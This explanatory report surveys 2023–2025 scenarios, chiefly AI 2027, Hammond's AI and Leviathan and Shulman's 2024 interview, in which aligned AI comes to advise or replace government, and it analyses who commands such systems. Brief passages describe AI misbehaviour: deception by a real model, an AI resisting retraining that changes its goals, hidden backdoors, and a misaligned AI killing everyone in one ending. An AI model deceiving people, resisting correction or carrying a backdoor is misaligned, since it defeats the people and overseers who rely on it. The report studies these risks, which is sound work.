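# Stories of Aligned AI Taking Over Government, 2023–2025

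## What these stories are and how to read them

Between 2023 and 2025, several forecasters, policy writers and one novelist published detailed accounts of futures in which AI systems take over much of the work of government. These systems mostly do what their makers trained them to do rather than rebel. People find them useful, and they gradually come to advise governments, run their offices or replace them.

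*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) is the best known of these stories, and one of its scenes shows the kind of situation this report covers. In September 2028, shortly before a US presidential election, an AI called Safer-4, far more capable than any human, is already advising the American government. At town halls, voters ask the Vice President, who is running for president, who controls the AIs. He alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4, but gives no details. The group is the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company executives and government officials that commands the leading AI. His opponent demands more information and says Congress should be in charge instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow. Most of the public accepts this, and he wins easily in November.

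Nothing in the scene depends on a fault in the AI. Safer-4 follows its orders. The voters want to know who gives them.

### The terms

An AI system is aligned if its goals are the ones its developers meant it to have. A navigation app that finds the quickest route is aligned if its developers meant it to do that. So is one that sends drivers past shops that pay for visits, if that is what its developers intended, even though the drivers might object.

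A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It would have the sort of lead over people in tax law, engineering and speechwriting that chess programs have only in chess. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe Safer-4 as much better than Einstein at physics and, more relevant to the question of who governs, much better than Bismarck at politics.

Governing functions are advising on policy, administering it, judging disputes, negotiating with other states, enforcing rules and setting goals. Managing a town's parking involves most of them. The council decides that the high street should favour short visits, a consultant recommends a charge, an office issues permits, a warden writes tickets and a tribunal hears appeals. Much of this work is routine, but some of it requires discretion, as when the warden lets off a driver who ran into the chemist's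 for a sick child. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) treats the automation of discretionary decisions inside agencies as one of the main ways advanced AI could upset the balance between state power and citizens' liberty.

Another distinction is between formal authority, the legal right to decide, and actual authority, which belongs to whoever's judgement settles the outcome. A patient signs the consent form for an operation, but the surgeon's advice has usually settled the matter already. In *AI 2027*, some of the American delegates at a June 2028 summit wear earpieces through which Safer-4 advises them, and the Chinese delegates carry laptops that connect them to their own AI system. The humans keep up the formalities while the AIs steer the talks. No legislature has voted to transfer any power, and the shift in actual authority is easy to miss because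 it doesn't require a vote.

Alignment determines whether an AI obeys but not whom it obeys, and all the stories depend on who that is. In November 2027 of the *AI 2027* timeline, the people running the project start to grasp that an aligned system "will follow human orders—but which humans?" The answer should be in the Spec, the written document that states the goals, rules and chain of command an AI system is trained to follow, but at that point the Spec is vague and seems to put company leadership at the top. The same training methods could produce a system loyal to one executive, to a committee or to the law; the authors think that if developers can align AIs to particular people, they can very likely align them to the rule of law too. In the ending with the town halls, the engineers succeed completely but the political problem grows, because, according to the summary of *AI 2027*, the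 superintelligence is aligned to senior company and government officials, which gives them power over the fate of humanity.

### The five works

The oldest of these stories is *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays that the policy writer Samuel Hammond began on 23 August 2023 and that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, carries on its website. The third essay follows what Hammond calls the default path, in which government barely adapts and private AI services take over its functions. It moves in four-year blocks from 2024 to 2040 and beyond. He offers it as informed speculation, useful for planning if nothing else. It is also a warning, since by the end nobody has the power to stop a dangerous experiment.

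*Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) presents the hopeful case. It is a long interview, published by the 80,000 Hours podcast on 5 July 2024, with a researcher known for concrete pictures of how superhuman AI might play out. Shulman says that politicians, bureaucrats and voters all do cognitive work, which is where he expects AI to make the most difference. He argues that trustworthy AI advisers could make existing governments much better at this work. He draws on cases, chiefly the COVID-19 pandemic, and gives no dates for future developments.

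In early 2025 the blogger L Rudolf L published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, a three-part forecast of how things might go if current trends in AI continue. The story is extremely specific on purpose.

Kirkus Reviews (2025) gives the publication date of Ray Nayler's novel *Where the Axe Is Buried* as 1 April 2025 and calls the future in it grim and believable. According to The Irish Times (2025), the West in the novel has ceded government to AI Prime Ministers. One of them later malfunctions, so alignment is less secure in this story than in any of the others covered here.

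*AI 2027*, a forecast with two endings, appeared in the same month as the novel. In the "race" ending, the leading company continues with an AI that has its own goals, and the AI kills everyone. The Oversight Committee and the town halls appear in the "slowdown" ending.

### How people write a scenario

A scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future. Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, had tried the form alone before the team took it up. For *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021), he wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking that history as given, and continued this way to 2026. He worked forwards because real events unfold in that order and aren't arranged to prove a point, whereas most authors start from the ending they want and build the story to reach it. He also admitted that he had to make up a good deal, and expected events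 to diverge quickly from his version.

*AI 2027* used the same method on a larger scale. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play the companies and governments and decide turn by turn what to do. They also drew on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in the technical side. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in 2026 that the result was the team's best guess, at each moment, of what was most likely to happen next.

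That is an accurate account of the race ending, but the authors wrote the slowdown ending differently. After finishing the race ending, they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that this was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. So in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where an aligned AI helps run the country, the authors chose the outcome beforehand. They present it as the likeliest way for humans to remain in control, which is a weaker claim than saying it is likely. They also stress that it is not a recommendation and that they disagree with many of the choices people make in it.

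AI Futures Project published its recommendation separately from *AI 2027*, in *AI 2040* (2026). It is a plan in story form, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence by about ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan's central proposal as a verified slowdown under a deal between the major powers. The two works look much alike, so a reader could mistake the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for a plan, or *AI 2040* for a prediction.

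Professional planners usually write several short futures and test a strategy against all of them. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Four GEO Scenarios* (2026) sets out four versions of the world economy to 2040, chosen to be plausible and challenging. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* recommends the same kind of stress test for AI policy. A set of four covers more possibilities than one long story, but the long story has to show how each event leads to the next. That is most of what a reader needs when asking how an AI might come to govern.

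Long stories are good at exposing gaps because a writer who has to cover March 2028 can't skip it. In *AI 2027*, the presidential primaries arrive while the Oversight Committee controls an AI that would be the world's best campaign adviser, so the story has to establish which candidates may consult it and who would find out if one did so in secret. An essay asserting that "humans stay in control" doesn't have to address these questions.

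Specific detail also makes it easier for readers to find a story's gaps. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, L Rudolf L writes that by 2027 developers know how to train a model either to allow or to resist later training that changes its goals. Willingness to allow such training is called corrigibility, and everything in the story that relies on obedient AI depends on it. One commenter objected that L Rudolf L was in effect announcing that corrigibility is solved, and another agreed and asked for the reasoning.

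Readers can also check specific claims later. *AI 2027* lists several correct predictions from the 2021 piece, including models that reason in written steps, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. It's a good record, but these predictions are all about technology, trade or money, and none is about who rules. The team is also less confident about the later parts of the newer scenario. Up to the end of 2026, they were largely extending trends in computing power and test scores. All the governing by aligned AI comes after October 2027, by which point they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields. They compare this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

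### What ten likely steps add up to

This work cannot give the probability that a story will come true. *AI 2027* comes with odds from its authors, but they are for dates, not for the chance that a committee ends up commanding the AI and allows a fair election. The authors' mode, the year they thought most likely for AI that matches humans across the board, was 2027. Their medians, the years by which each of them thought the odds reached even, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The medians are later because 2027 can be more likely than any other single year while most of the probability is spread over the years after it. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that things would go more slowly about four times in five. By 2026 Kokotajlo's median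 for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

For that one would need the chance of every step together. Suppose a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely. If the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the others, the chance of all ten is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

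0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

At 90% a step, the chance that all ten steps happen is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, or about 35%. A reader who finds each step probable may still have accepted a story with one chance in nine of happening.

Steps in a political story are seldom independent, though. All ten might depend on whether the committee's members keep trusting each other. Suppose there is a 75% chance that they do, and that each step succeeds 95% of the time if they do and 35% of the time if they don't. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. But the chance of all ten is now 0.75 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.35¹⁰, or about 45%. If the ten steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%. Dependence can also lower the chance below the 11% for independent steps, in principle to zero, when success at one step provokes resistance at the next.

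Some stories, however, were written forwards. Kokotajlo took each finished year as given before starting on the next, so any percentage he attached to a step would already assume all the earlier steps. Such percentages can be multiplied even when the steps depend on each other, because the chance of A and B is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Ten steps at 80% each again come to 11%.

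The chance that AI ends up steering a government is the sum of the chances of the many routes that could lead there, including routes nobody has written down, so it can be higher than the 11% chance of a single story. A story's low odds are a reason not to plan around that story alone, but they are little help in judging whether AI will end up governing some other way.

Adding detail to a story makes it seem more likely to readers, when it should make it seem less likely. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* draws this lesson for futurists from a July 1982 experiment with professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and their typical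 answer was 0.47%. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future containing both also contains the suspension. But the invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, which made it easy to imagine.

Scenarios give causes for events throughout. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down. A vote to slow down by any margin is more likely than a 6–4 vote, but the exact tally makes the scene read like a news report. Scenario writers know they are depicting one future among many, and accept this in order to be concrete.

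### Questions for every case

No single one of these stories is very likely, so the useful part of each is its mechanism. A reader can start with the steps by which the AI gains its role. It might do so through a law, a government contract, or habit, as officials find that its advice is always good. If a story leaves out a step, vivid writing doesn't make up for it.

The next question is who commands the AI. The test is whose order it follows when two people with a claim to its obedience want different things, which an organisation chart may not show.

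Whether the public knows about an arrangement is a separate question from whether it has agreed to it. People can know about an arrangement they never approved, or approve one they don't understand. The voters at the town hall have heard that some group of experts is in charge, but not what it tells the AI to do. The closest anyone comes to asking for their consent is the election that the Vice President wins.

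Another question is whether anyone could undo the takeover. Writers on AI call it lock-in when nobody can any longer remove a set of rulers or values. A legal right to dismiss the AI, or the people who command it, may be of little use once ministries, factories and armies can't run without the AI. The opposition candidate in 2028 wants to put Safer-4 under Congress, but he doesn't say how Congress would take control of it if the committee refused.

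## "AI and Leviathan" (2023): private AI services replace public ones

In Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan*, a series on the Foundation for American Innovation website, government shrinks because private firms use AI to do its jobs faster, and people stop waiting for the government to do them. The series has no Oversight Committee, and no legislature in it appoints an AI to any position.

The series opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothes. A wearer might spot a friend's thyroid lump in time, but privacy would be gone. Hammond went through the possible responses in *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology. People could get used to being seen, line their homes with copper, or let the government confiscate the glasses and keep them for itself. He expected some mixture of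 these and ruled out only the possibility that nothing would change.

### Why cheap monitoring might shrink a state

The theory behind the story comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who explained why companies hire staff when they could buy everything from contractors. Companies face transaction costs in finding contractors, agreeing terms and checking the work. When these costs are high, it is cheaper to hire and supervise staff. Hammond applies this to governments in the second essay on the Foundation for American Innovation site. People could in principle own rights to clean air and bargain with every polluter, but the bargaining would cost far too much, so the state taxes pollution instead. If AI agents could bargain for almost nothing, that argument for the tax would weaken.

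Hammond sorts transaction costs into bargaining and coordination, search and information, and monitoring and enforcement. Ride-hailing changed all three at once. Cities used to license taxi drivers partly because a passenger at the kerb could not judge a driver. An app finds the driver, sets the price and tracks the journey, and its ratings give passengers much of the assurance that a licence did. According to Hammond, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and control of the trade passed from a public commission to competing platforms. He gives no source for the figures. He writes that traditional taxis often survive only because of privileges such as special access to the airport.

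The taxi story shows a public function moving into private hands without a law transferring it. It doesn't show that easier monitoring generally weakens the state, and a study Hammond cites found the opposite. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, which grew as railways and the telegraph let politicians monitor distant officials.

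Hammond expects AI to work differently in liberal countries because private firms adopt it faster and because constitutional rights restrain the state much more than firms. If AI could detect lies with 99.999% reliability, the Fifth Amendment would still let a suspect refuse the test. But an employer could run it on a secret recording of an employee's face, and the law against doing so would be almost impossible to enforce. So companies end up doing the most intrusive monitoring. The second reason doesn't apply in a country whose government ignores such rights, and Hammond's example of a state that used information technology to tighten its control is China.

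### The default path, 2024 to 2045

The third essay, dated 11 September 2023 by the Foundation for American Innovation, turns the theory into a timeline. In the first period, up to 2027, most online content becomes synthetic, and companies hand paperwork and regulatory compliance to AI. By 2029, developers can build an AI that nobody can tell from a human on most tasks. Hammond takes this date from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI.

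In Hammond's scenario for 2028 to 2031, alignment gets easier as models grow, and the biggest ones prove "eminently controllable", so the usual machine rebellion never happens. The US government requires safety evaluations for the most powerful models. AI lobbyists flood congressional offices with emails, and with calls in the local dialect of each member's constituents. Most of the resulting proposals fail, and the reforms that pass are too modest.

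Public institutions begin to fail between 2032 and 2035, mostly because they can't keep up with the volume of work. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, which push more and more civil and commercial cases into private arbitration, where an AI judge can read terabytes of evidence and rule in an afternoon. AI accountants make tax returns so convoluted that the tax authority can audit only a much smaller share of them. New drugs pile up at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and patients turn to grey markets. Human inspectors still visit farms and workplaces, but consumers have more trust in AI underwriters, which are firms that vouch for a product and check its maker automatically.

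Hammond compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a server so many requests that it can't answer anyone. In the interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he stressed that valid use on an unprecedented scale is enough to cause this, even if nobody means any harm. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 950, so it keeps up. If cheap AI lawyers double the filings to 1,900, the court leaves 900 cases undecided each year. After five years, a new case joins a queue of 4,500, which would take the court four and a half years to clear. Even if the judges are good, a litigant who needs an answer this month will look elsewhere.

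From 2036 to 2039 the same thing happens to local services. Families leave public schools for AI tutors and high-tech boarding schools. Neighbourhoods buy drones and pool their doorbell cameras, which alert residents when they recognise a known burglar by his walk. The federal government contracts out its big projects to companies like Amazon, Palantir and SpaceX because it can no longer build even its own cloud computing. It also hands over administrative functions, until it is "a glorified nexus of competitive contracts".

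After 2040 many cities abandon their charters and reincorporate as companies. They raise money from investors, pay for security out of land rents, and scan every car at the city limits. Hammond sorts the world's countries into three groups: police states or monarchies on the Chinese or Gulf model, failed states, and open societies with Estonian-style electronic government fortified by AI. The strong states conquer their failed neighbours. America would also be a failed state if not for its scattered small jurisdictions, some of which flourish.

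In a later interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Hammond again discussed Estonia, this time as a model of "government-as-API", where public services are built so that other software can use them directly. Such a government could handle requests from a million AI agents as easily as from a thousand, which the American agencies in his timeline fail to do.

### Who holds the power

In this history, private AI services take over government functions in small steps, each wanted by someone such as a litigant, a shopper, or a parent. These people consent as customers rather than as citizens, and nobody decides that AI should govern. Officials keep their posts but have less and less to decide, like the officeholders in *A History of the Future*.

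Each AI obeys the firm that runs it, so who commands the AI depends on which firms matter most. A company's strongest sanction is to refuse service, since it can't send anyone to prison. Hammond lists this "right to exclude" among the advantages of private airports. After 2040, telecom companies refuse to carry traffic from unvetted users and algorithms. By then, computers powerful enough for advanced AI are everywhere, the public safety regime has broken down, and the owners of infrastructure decide who may deploy a new AI system, as governments once did.

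A ban from the only network in a walled city would be closer to exile than to the nuisance of being banned from one taxi app. Hammond trusts private providers partly because they compete, and he points out that anyone who dislikes a company's rules can move, quit or leave. But in the 2040s he describes, few people who can't afford private security leave the city limits, except to travel between secure zones.

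*All Watched Over* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that many providers would compete. More computing power, data and electricity make AI more capable, so AI is moving into ever larger data centres, and the few parties that can afford them may capture all the value. The essay warns that concentrated power could be the "default path", the same label Hammond gives to fragmentation. In Hammond's own timeline, the gap between the best private models and the freely available ones has widened by 2031, though he expects cheap computing to spread power out again later. His patchwork of rival providers never forms if the best systems stay expensive.

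### If government can adapt

Hammond openly states his main assumption that the US government "evolves minimally or not at all", which he blames on the Senate filibuster, judicial review, procurement rules and public-sector unions. In his story, high-trust countries with ministerial systems carry out sweeping civil service reforms in the same years. America's decline therefore comes as much from its institutions as from AI, and a reader who thinks those institutions could change in twenty years has little reason to accept the story's later periods.

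Speaking to the Center for Humane Technology, he said that taxi commissions by default don't build their own Uber. Failing companies close and new ones replace them, but there is only one federal government. He also said that Washington had remade itself before, under Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, and that doing so again would take something like DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to cut and reorganise federal agencies. He judged DOGE's record "a huge mixed bag". Its first target was the foreign aid agency. At the health department, where a friend of his had become chief information officer, the work included fixing incompatible file systems so that staff could send each other files. Daniel Barcay, one of the hosts, thought the chaotic transition was "quite avoidable". The other host, Aza Raskin, doubted the premise that AI can be controlled and pointed to a recent OpenAI model that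 deceived people more than its predecessors had.

The story ends just short of 2045 in Solano County, California, by then a free city of engineers and trillionaires. They have finished training a new model on a fusion-powered computer with billions of times the capacity of all human brains combined. They know it may be dangerous, but they badly want to turn it on. "Besides," Hammond writes, "who's going to stop them?" His point is that obedient AI wears down the institutions first, so nobody is left to restrain a possibly disobedient one when it arrives.

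The US military still exists in the story's 2040s, however, and works almost entirely on threats inside the country. A giant computer with its own fusion plant would be hard to hide. The ending works only if the army is too busy to intervene or the government is too dependent on the city's owners, and Hammond doesn't say which.

In June 2026 the real US government showed that it could stop a leading AI company within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June ordering it, on national security grounds, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*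 that the company had released them only three days earlier. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

This counts strongly against any version of Hammond's ending set in the 2020s. It is weaker evidence about his courts and regulators, because a government can stop a product with one letter if the company obeys, but clearing a backlog requires thousands of separate decisions. The episode also shows that having the power to intervene doesn't guarantee good judgement. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor ones that other public models could find.

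Hammond wants the government to monitor the leading labs. His later *Ninety-five theses on AI* defends mandatory safety testing and disclosure for training runs that cost over $100 million. Zvi Mowshowitz's point-by-point reply, *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain’t one*, goes further and counts close monitoring of the most advanced models, and the ability to intervene, among the country's most important interests.

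### "Silicon Blackmail"

Hammond's government loses power because it can't keep up with its work. In the "Big AI" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, governments work about as well as they do now but depend on a handful of American companies. The AI agents are capable but still need human supervision. Training costs keep out newcomers, and rules and pressure from investors lead developers to keep their best models closed. One of the scenario's two endings, "Silicon Blackmail", has two versions with different outcomes for Europe.

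The first version is in the PDF by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*. By mid-2027 three companies hold roughly 85% of the world market for advanced AI. At first they use their leverage quietly, in price negotiations and in contract terms that give them more customer data. Late that year the European Union tries to limit how they use training data. The companies coordinate their response and warn that they might have to degrade their European services or leave. Large European businesses tell the EU that losing access could eliminate millions of jobs. After months of talks the EU weakens its rules in return for minor concessions and presents the result as a victory.

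In 2028 the companies do the same to American states that want audits of AI used in hiring and lending, threatening to leave the strict states and offering to expand in the friendly ones. In Congress their executives testify about democratic values while their lobbyists warn of service disruptions that no administration would survive politically. By 2029 elections still happen and civil liberties are largely intact. Legislators keep their formal authority but have lost much of their actual power, and they draft rules to avoid provoking the companies.

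Özcan and colleagues call the states' position a prisoner's dilemma. The companies' offer to expand makes it one. Suppose two states each gain 2 if both regulate, because the companies would lose too much business by leaving both. If only one regulates, the companies leave it and expand in the other, so the first loses 5 and the second gains 3. If neither regulates, both get 0. Each state then does better by not regulating, whatever the other does, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other regulates and 0 instead of a loss of 5 if the other doesn't. Without the offer, a state that alone declined to regulate would gain nothing, so a simple agreement to regulate together would hold. With the offer, the states need somebody to enforce the agreement, which in America would be Congress, and Congress is under the same threat.

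In the web version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the trouble starts in early 2027, when the US President bars cloud providers from hosting large training runs for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The President claims the order applies abroad too. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and steeper fines for American firms, and two of the five biggest suspend their European operations. The other three lobby for weaker rules and later hint that they may leave as well. This time the Commission refuses to give in. Within weeks US firms begin pausing their services, and Europe scrambles to keep essential digital systems running.

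In one version a government keeps its services by yielding, and in the other a government loses them because it resists. The scenario's summary describes firms that even governments can't challenge, but in the web version Europe does challenge them and suffers more than it can easily bear. In the happier ending, "The agent economy", a challenge does less harm because a European company has trained a model nearly as good as the American ones. When the American firms threaten to leave, one goes and four stay.

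That contrast is the best argument in the scenario, and it also exposes a weakness in the company's threat to leave Europe. The company can make the threat many times, but if it leaves, it gives up its European revenue and opens a large market to a rival whose substitute would end its leverage.

*Europe 2031*, a later story, gives the leverage to the US government instead, which rations Europe's access to computing power, according to Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the earlier scenario, is among the people behind the new one, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. In *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, the critic Max von Thun agrees that Washington has this leverage but rejects the story's remedy of hosting more foreign-owned data centres under European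 jurisdiction. He writes that American providers already control 70% of Europe's computing infrastructure and that no European law could stop Washington from using it as a weapon. The events of June 2026 fit this view better than they fit "Silicon Blackmail", because European customers lost two models overnight on a government's order, and the company objected.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* proposes twenty policies that perform well in all five of the think tank's scenarios. These works aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The think tank's acknowledgements include Hammond's co-author Justin Bullock, as well as Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*.

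### The narrow corridor

In his 2023 essays, Hammond left the constructive part, a strong but constrained state that uses AI well, for a fourth instalment. A 2025 paper he co-wrote with Bullock and colleagues takes up that task. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does at least as well as 90% of skilled adults at many kinds of mental work.

Their framework comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the powers of state and society balance. Too strong a state becomes a despotic Leviathan that suppresses its people, while too weak a state is an absent Leviathan that can't keep order or protect anyone's rights. The corridor is narrow because state and society both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can suddenly strengthen one of them. Hammond had already used the idea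 in his second essay to contrast Switzerland, whose decentralised cantons rest on a well-ordered state, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left the Taliban to supply order.

In the 2023 timeline, America leaves the corridor on the side of the absent state, but the paper treats despotism as a real danger too. One route to despotism is perfect enforcement. In 2022 the US road safety regulator made Tesla recall its self-driving software for rolling slowly through stop signs, a behavior the software had learned from human drivers. People often do this at empty junctions, and the law lets police officers decide whether to act. Once software makes every case visible, that discretion disappears and a tolerable rule becomes harsh.

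The paper also says that if AGI is controllable, and nobody has deliberately built ways for many people to share in directing it, control will naturally pass to "very few actors". Hammond's timeline only implies this. Bullock and colleagues are writing about government agencies, but the reasoning applies equally to the three companies in "Silicon Blackmail", and in both cases better alignment makes the few in control more effective.

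The paper's remedies include privacy tools that would let an agency check one fact about a person without seeing the whole file. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model reaches its outputs, would let outsiders inspect official decisions. Agencies would combine AI with human officials who remain accountable, and antitrust law would adapt to concentrated AI markets. Citizens could have "digital twins", AI models of their own preferences, to speak for them when there are too many consultations to attend, though the paper concedes that it isn't clear who should choose the training data. Governments would also rehearse possible failures and try out new institutions on a small scale.

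One working example is Community Notes on the social network X. It promotes a correction when users who usually disagree both find it helpful, and anyone can inspect its code. It handles a huge volume of posts without a central censor. But a note only adds context to a post, whereas a court must be able to enforce a decision to take away someone's house or children.

The larger problem is that nearly all these remedies need a capable government to carry them out, and the authors admit that they require more adaptive policymaking than most governments are used to. Antitrust is the remedy aimed most directly at a handful of dominant AI companies, but in Hammond's timeline, the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that would have to bring the cases, can enforce only a small part of its jurisdiction by 2035.

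## Carl Shulman's account (2024): governments come to rely on AI advisers

In Hammond's timeline, litigants and companies get capable AI but American officials mostly don't, so the courts and agencies fall behind. In his July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman instead assumes that presidents, health officials and voters all have AI advisers far better than any human expert. Officials keep their posts and still make the decisions, but they have a much clearer idea of what each one will lead to.

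Shulman expects the biggest change in questions that people now treat as matters of judgement, such as whether a reform will work or what a foreign leader intends. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, a politician who benefits from it will talk as if the chance were 100%, an opponent will talk as if it were zero, and most voters can't easily find out that both are exaggerating. An adviser that reliably gave the 70% figure would still leave people uncertain, but a government could use that figure to plan.

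### COVID-19 with better advice

Shulman works through the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage. Years before the first case, researchers knew from SARS and MERS that coronaviruses were a likely source of the next pandemic. An AI adviser would have multiplied the yearly chance of a pandemic by its cost, and Shulman thinks the result would have justified spending up to $100 billion a year on prevention. By his damage estimate, spending that much would break even if it prevented one such pandemic a century. Some of the money would have paid for surveillance networks and sensors, which might have detected the new pathogen when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

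The next failure was in Wuhan, where local officials may have held back bad news to protect their careers. In Shulman's version, the national leadership has an AI that reads the mixed reports and newspaper articles, works out what is happening in the city and forecasts the damage to the economy and the party. The local official also has an AI adviser, which recommends raising the alarm. If he follows that advice and his superiors are angry, he can point to it in his defense, but he can no longer decide what Beijing hears. Everyone else benefits from that in this case, but the same arrangement would give a central government more control over its provinces, whatever the government's aims.

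With an early warning, governments could have stopped flights and traced contacts while containment was still possible. The adviser would have judged whether a tracing scheme was good enough and, if not, what to change.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped others from testing for the virus while it botched and delayed its own test. The AI adviser Shulman imagines would have shown the president how an unmonitored epidemic could hurt his chances of re-election, giving him a reason to overrule the agency. It would also have argued for a much larger Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production of vaccines in advance. Shulman thinks spending at least ten times as much would have been worthwhile. He also thinks European governments that haggled over vaccine prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

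President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election. An AI adviser would have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. It would have warned of likely obstacles, such as quibbling over which version of the virus to use and a commission going home for the weekend instead of deciding three days sooner. It would also have named the officials to replace and the regulations to cancel. Later, when many conservatives turned against vaccines, even an AI built by conservatives would have told them that refusing vaccines was killing their own voters.

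Politicians often avoid doing what they know they should because they fear blame. A leader who pays for a vaccine that fails looks foolish, while one who buys too little too late can usually avoid responsibility for the deaths. Shulman expects a trusted public adviser, which he calls HonestGPT, to change these incentives. Leaders who follow its advice can cite it if things go wrong, and those who ignore it look much worse because everyone knows what it recommended. The advice has to be public for this to work, because a president could ignore a private adviser without political consequences.

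Shulman tells the story with hindsight about which decisions turned out badly. In early 2020, the adviser could have given only a probability that a fast vaccine would work. Shulman replies in part that the people who best understood the subject already thought vaccines could arrive much faster than in the past, and that they got too little attention. A harder problem is that in his example, the policy that helps the president win is also better for the country. When the winning policy is worse for the country, an adviser that is excellent at getting a president re-elected endangers everyone else.

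### Which adviser to believe

Someone who asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI has good reason to doubt the answer. Shulman takes this problem seriously and thinks his whole account may depend on verifiable honesty.

One check is to train a model on text that stops in 2021, ask it what happened in 2022 and score its answers. This produces plenty of data on small events such as changes in workers' careers, because a million careers are largely independent of each other. Large events are harder because there is only one history to learn from. If developers adjust a model until it predicts the 2008 recession correctly, they also give it information about unemployment and health in the following years, so questions about those no longer test its forecasting. An adviser's record will therefore be thinnest on wars and financial crises, where a cabinet would most like to rely on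 it.

Shulman suggests testing rules of reasoning on questions whose answers can be checked, then applying the best rules to questions whose answers can't. He gives the example of Registered Reports, studies that some journals now accept or reject before anyone has seen the results. Only around half of the studies in leading journals replicate, meaning that a repeat finds the same result, but Registered Reports replicate about as well as they should. Developers could test a set of rules further by training an AI to deceive people while following the rules. If even a very capable AI fails, propagandists will probably fail too.

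Rivals could also build their own advisers. Computer scientists on the left and right would each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability tools to find which claims it represents as true. If the models gave the same answers, even voters who didn't understand the technology would have a reason to believe them, much as people believe in dinosaurs partly because scientists of every religion do. A newspaper could print each party's claim beside the AI's estimate, and anyone could catch a false report of that estimate as easily as an error in arithmetic.

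However, agreement between models is good evidence only if their errors are independent. Models that two teams train on the same internet text may make the same mistake, which would then look like confirmation.

Shulman also admits that the method is suited to mature technology. Early on, one company or country may be well ahead and refuse to hand over its model, since its bargaining power comes from the model. The side that is behind could still use its own weaker AI to cross-examine the stronger one, because checking an argument is easier than coming up with it. Neither side could easily rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model change its behaviour. Russia and China, similarly, can't find every flaw in Windows. Shulman said in 2024 that it would be very difficult to be sure an AI from another company or country had the loyalties its makers claimed.

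### Leaders and voters who don't want the truth

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however intelligent the adviser. He also said that people already ignore sources with excellent records, and that politics is partly a fight for power, so better information may just make people more effective at fighting for it.

In reply to the first objection, Shulman says that some people forecast political and social events better than others, so such forecasting must be a skill. On the second, he points out that leaders don't need to persuade everyone before they act. A president can use an AI that allies have built or audited, and he wants results because he could lose his job if he fails. AI would also ease the shortage of trusted staff who can track an order through the agencies and see where it gets stuck.

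Wiblin illustrates the third objection with the 2020 election. Trump's opponents were less keen on a vaccine arriving before election day than after it, so they might have asked their own advisers how to delay it. Shulman answers that most people would find such sabotage appalling, and that it works only when voters blame the wrong side. If even 5% of voters took seriously an honest AI's account of who was responsible and switched their votes accordingly, he says, politicians would have a strong reason to avoid sabotage.

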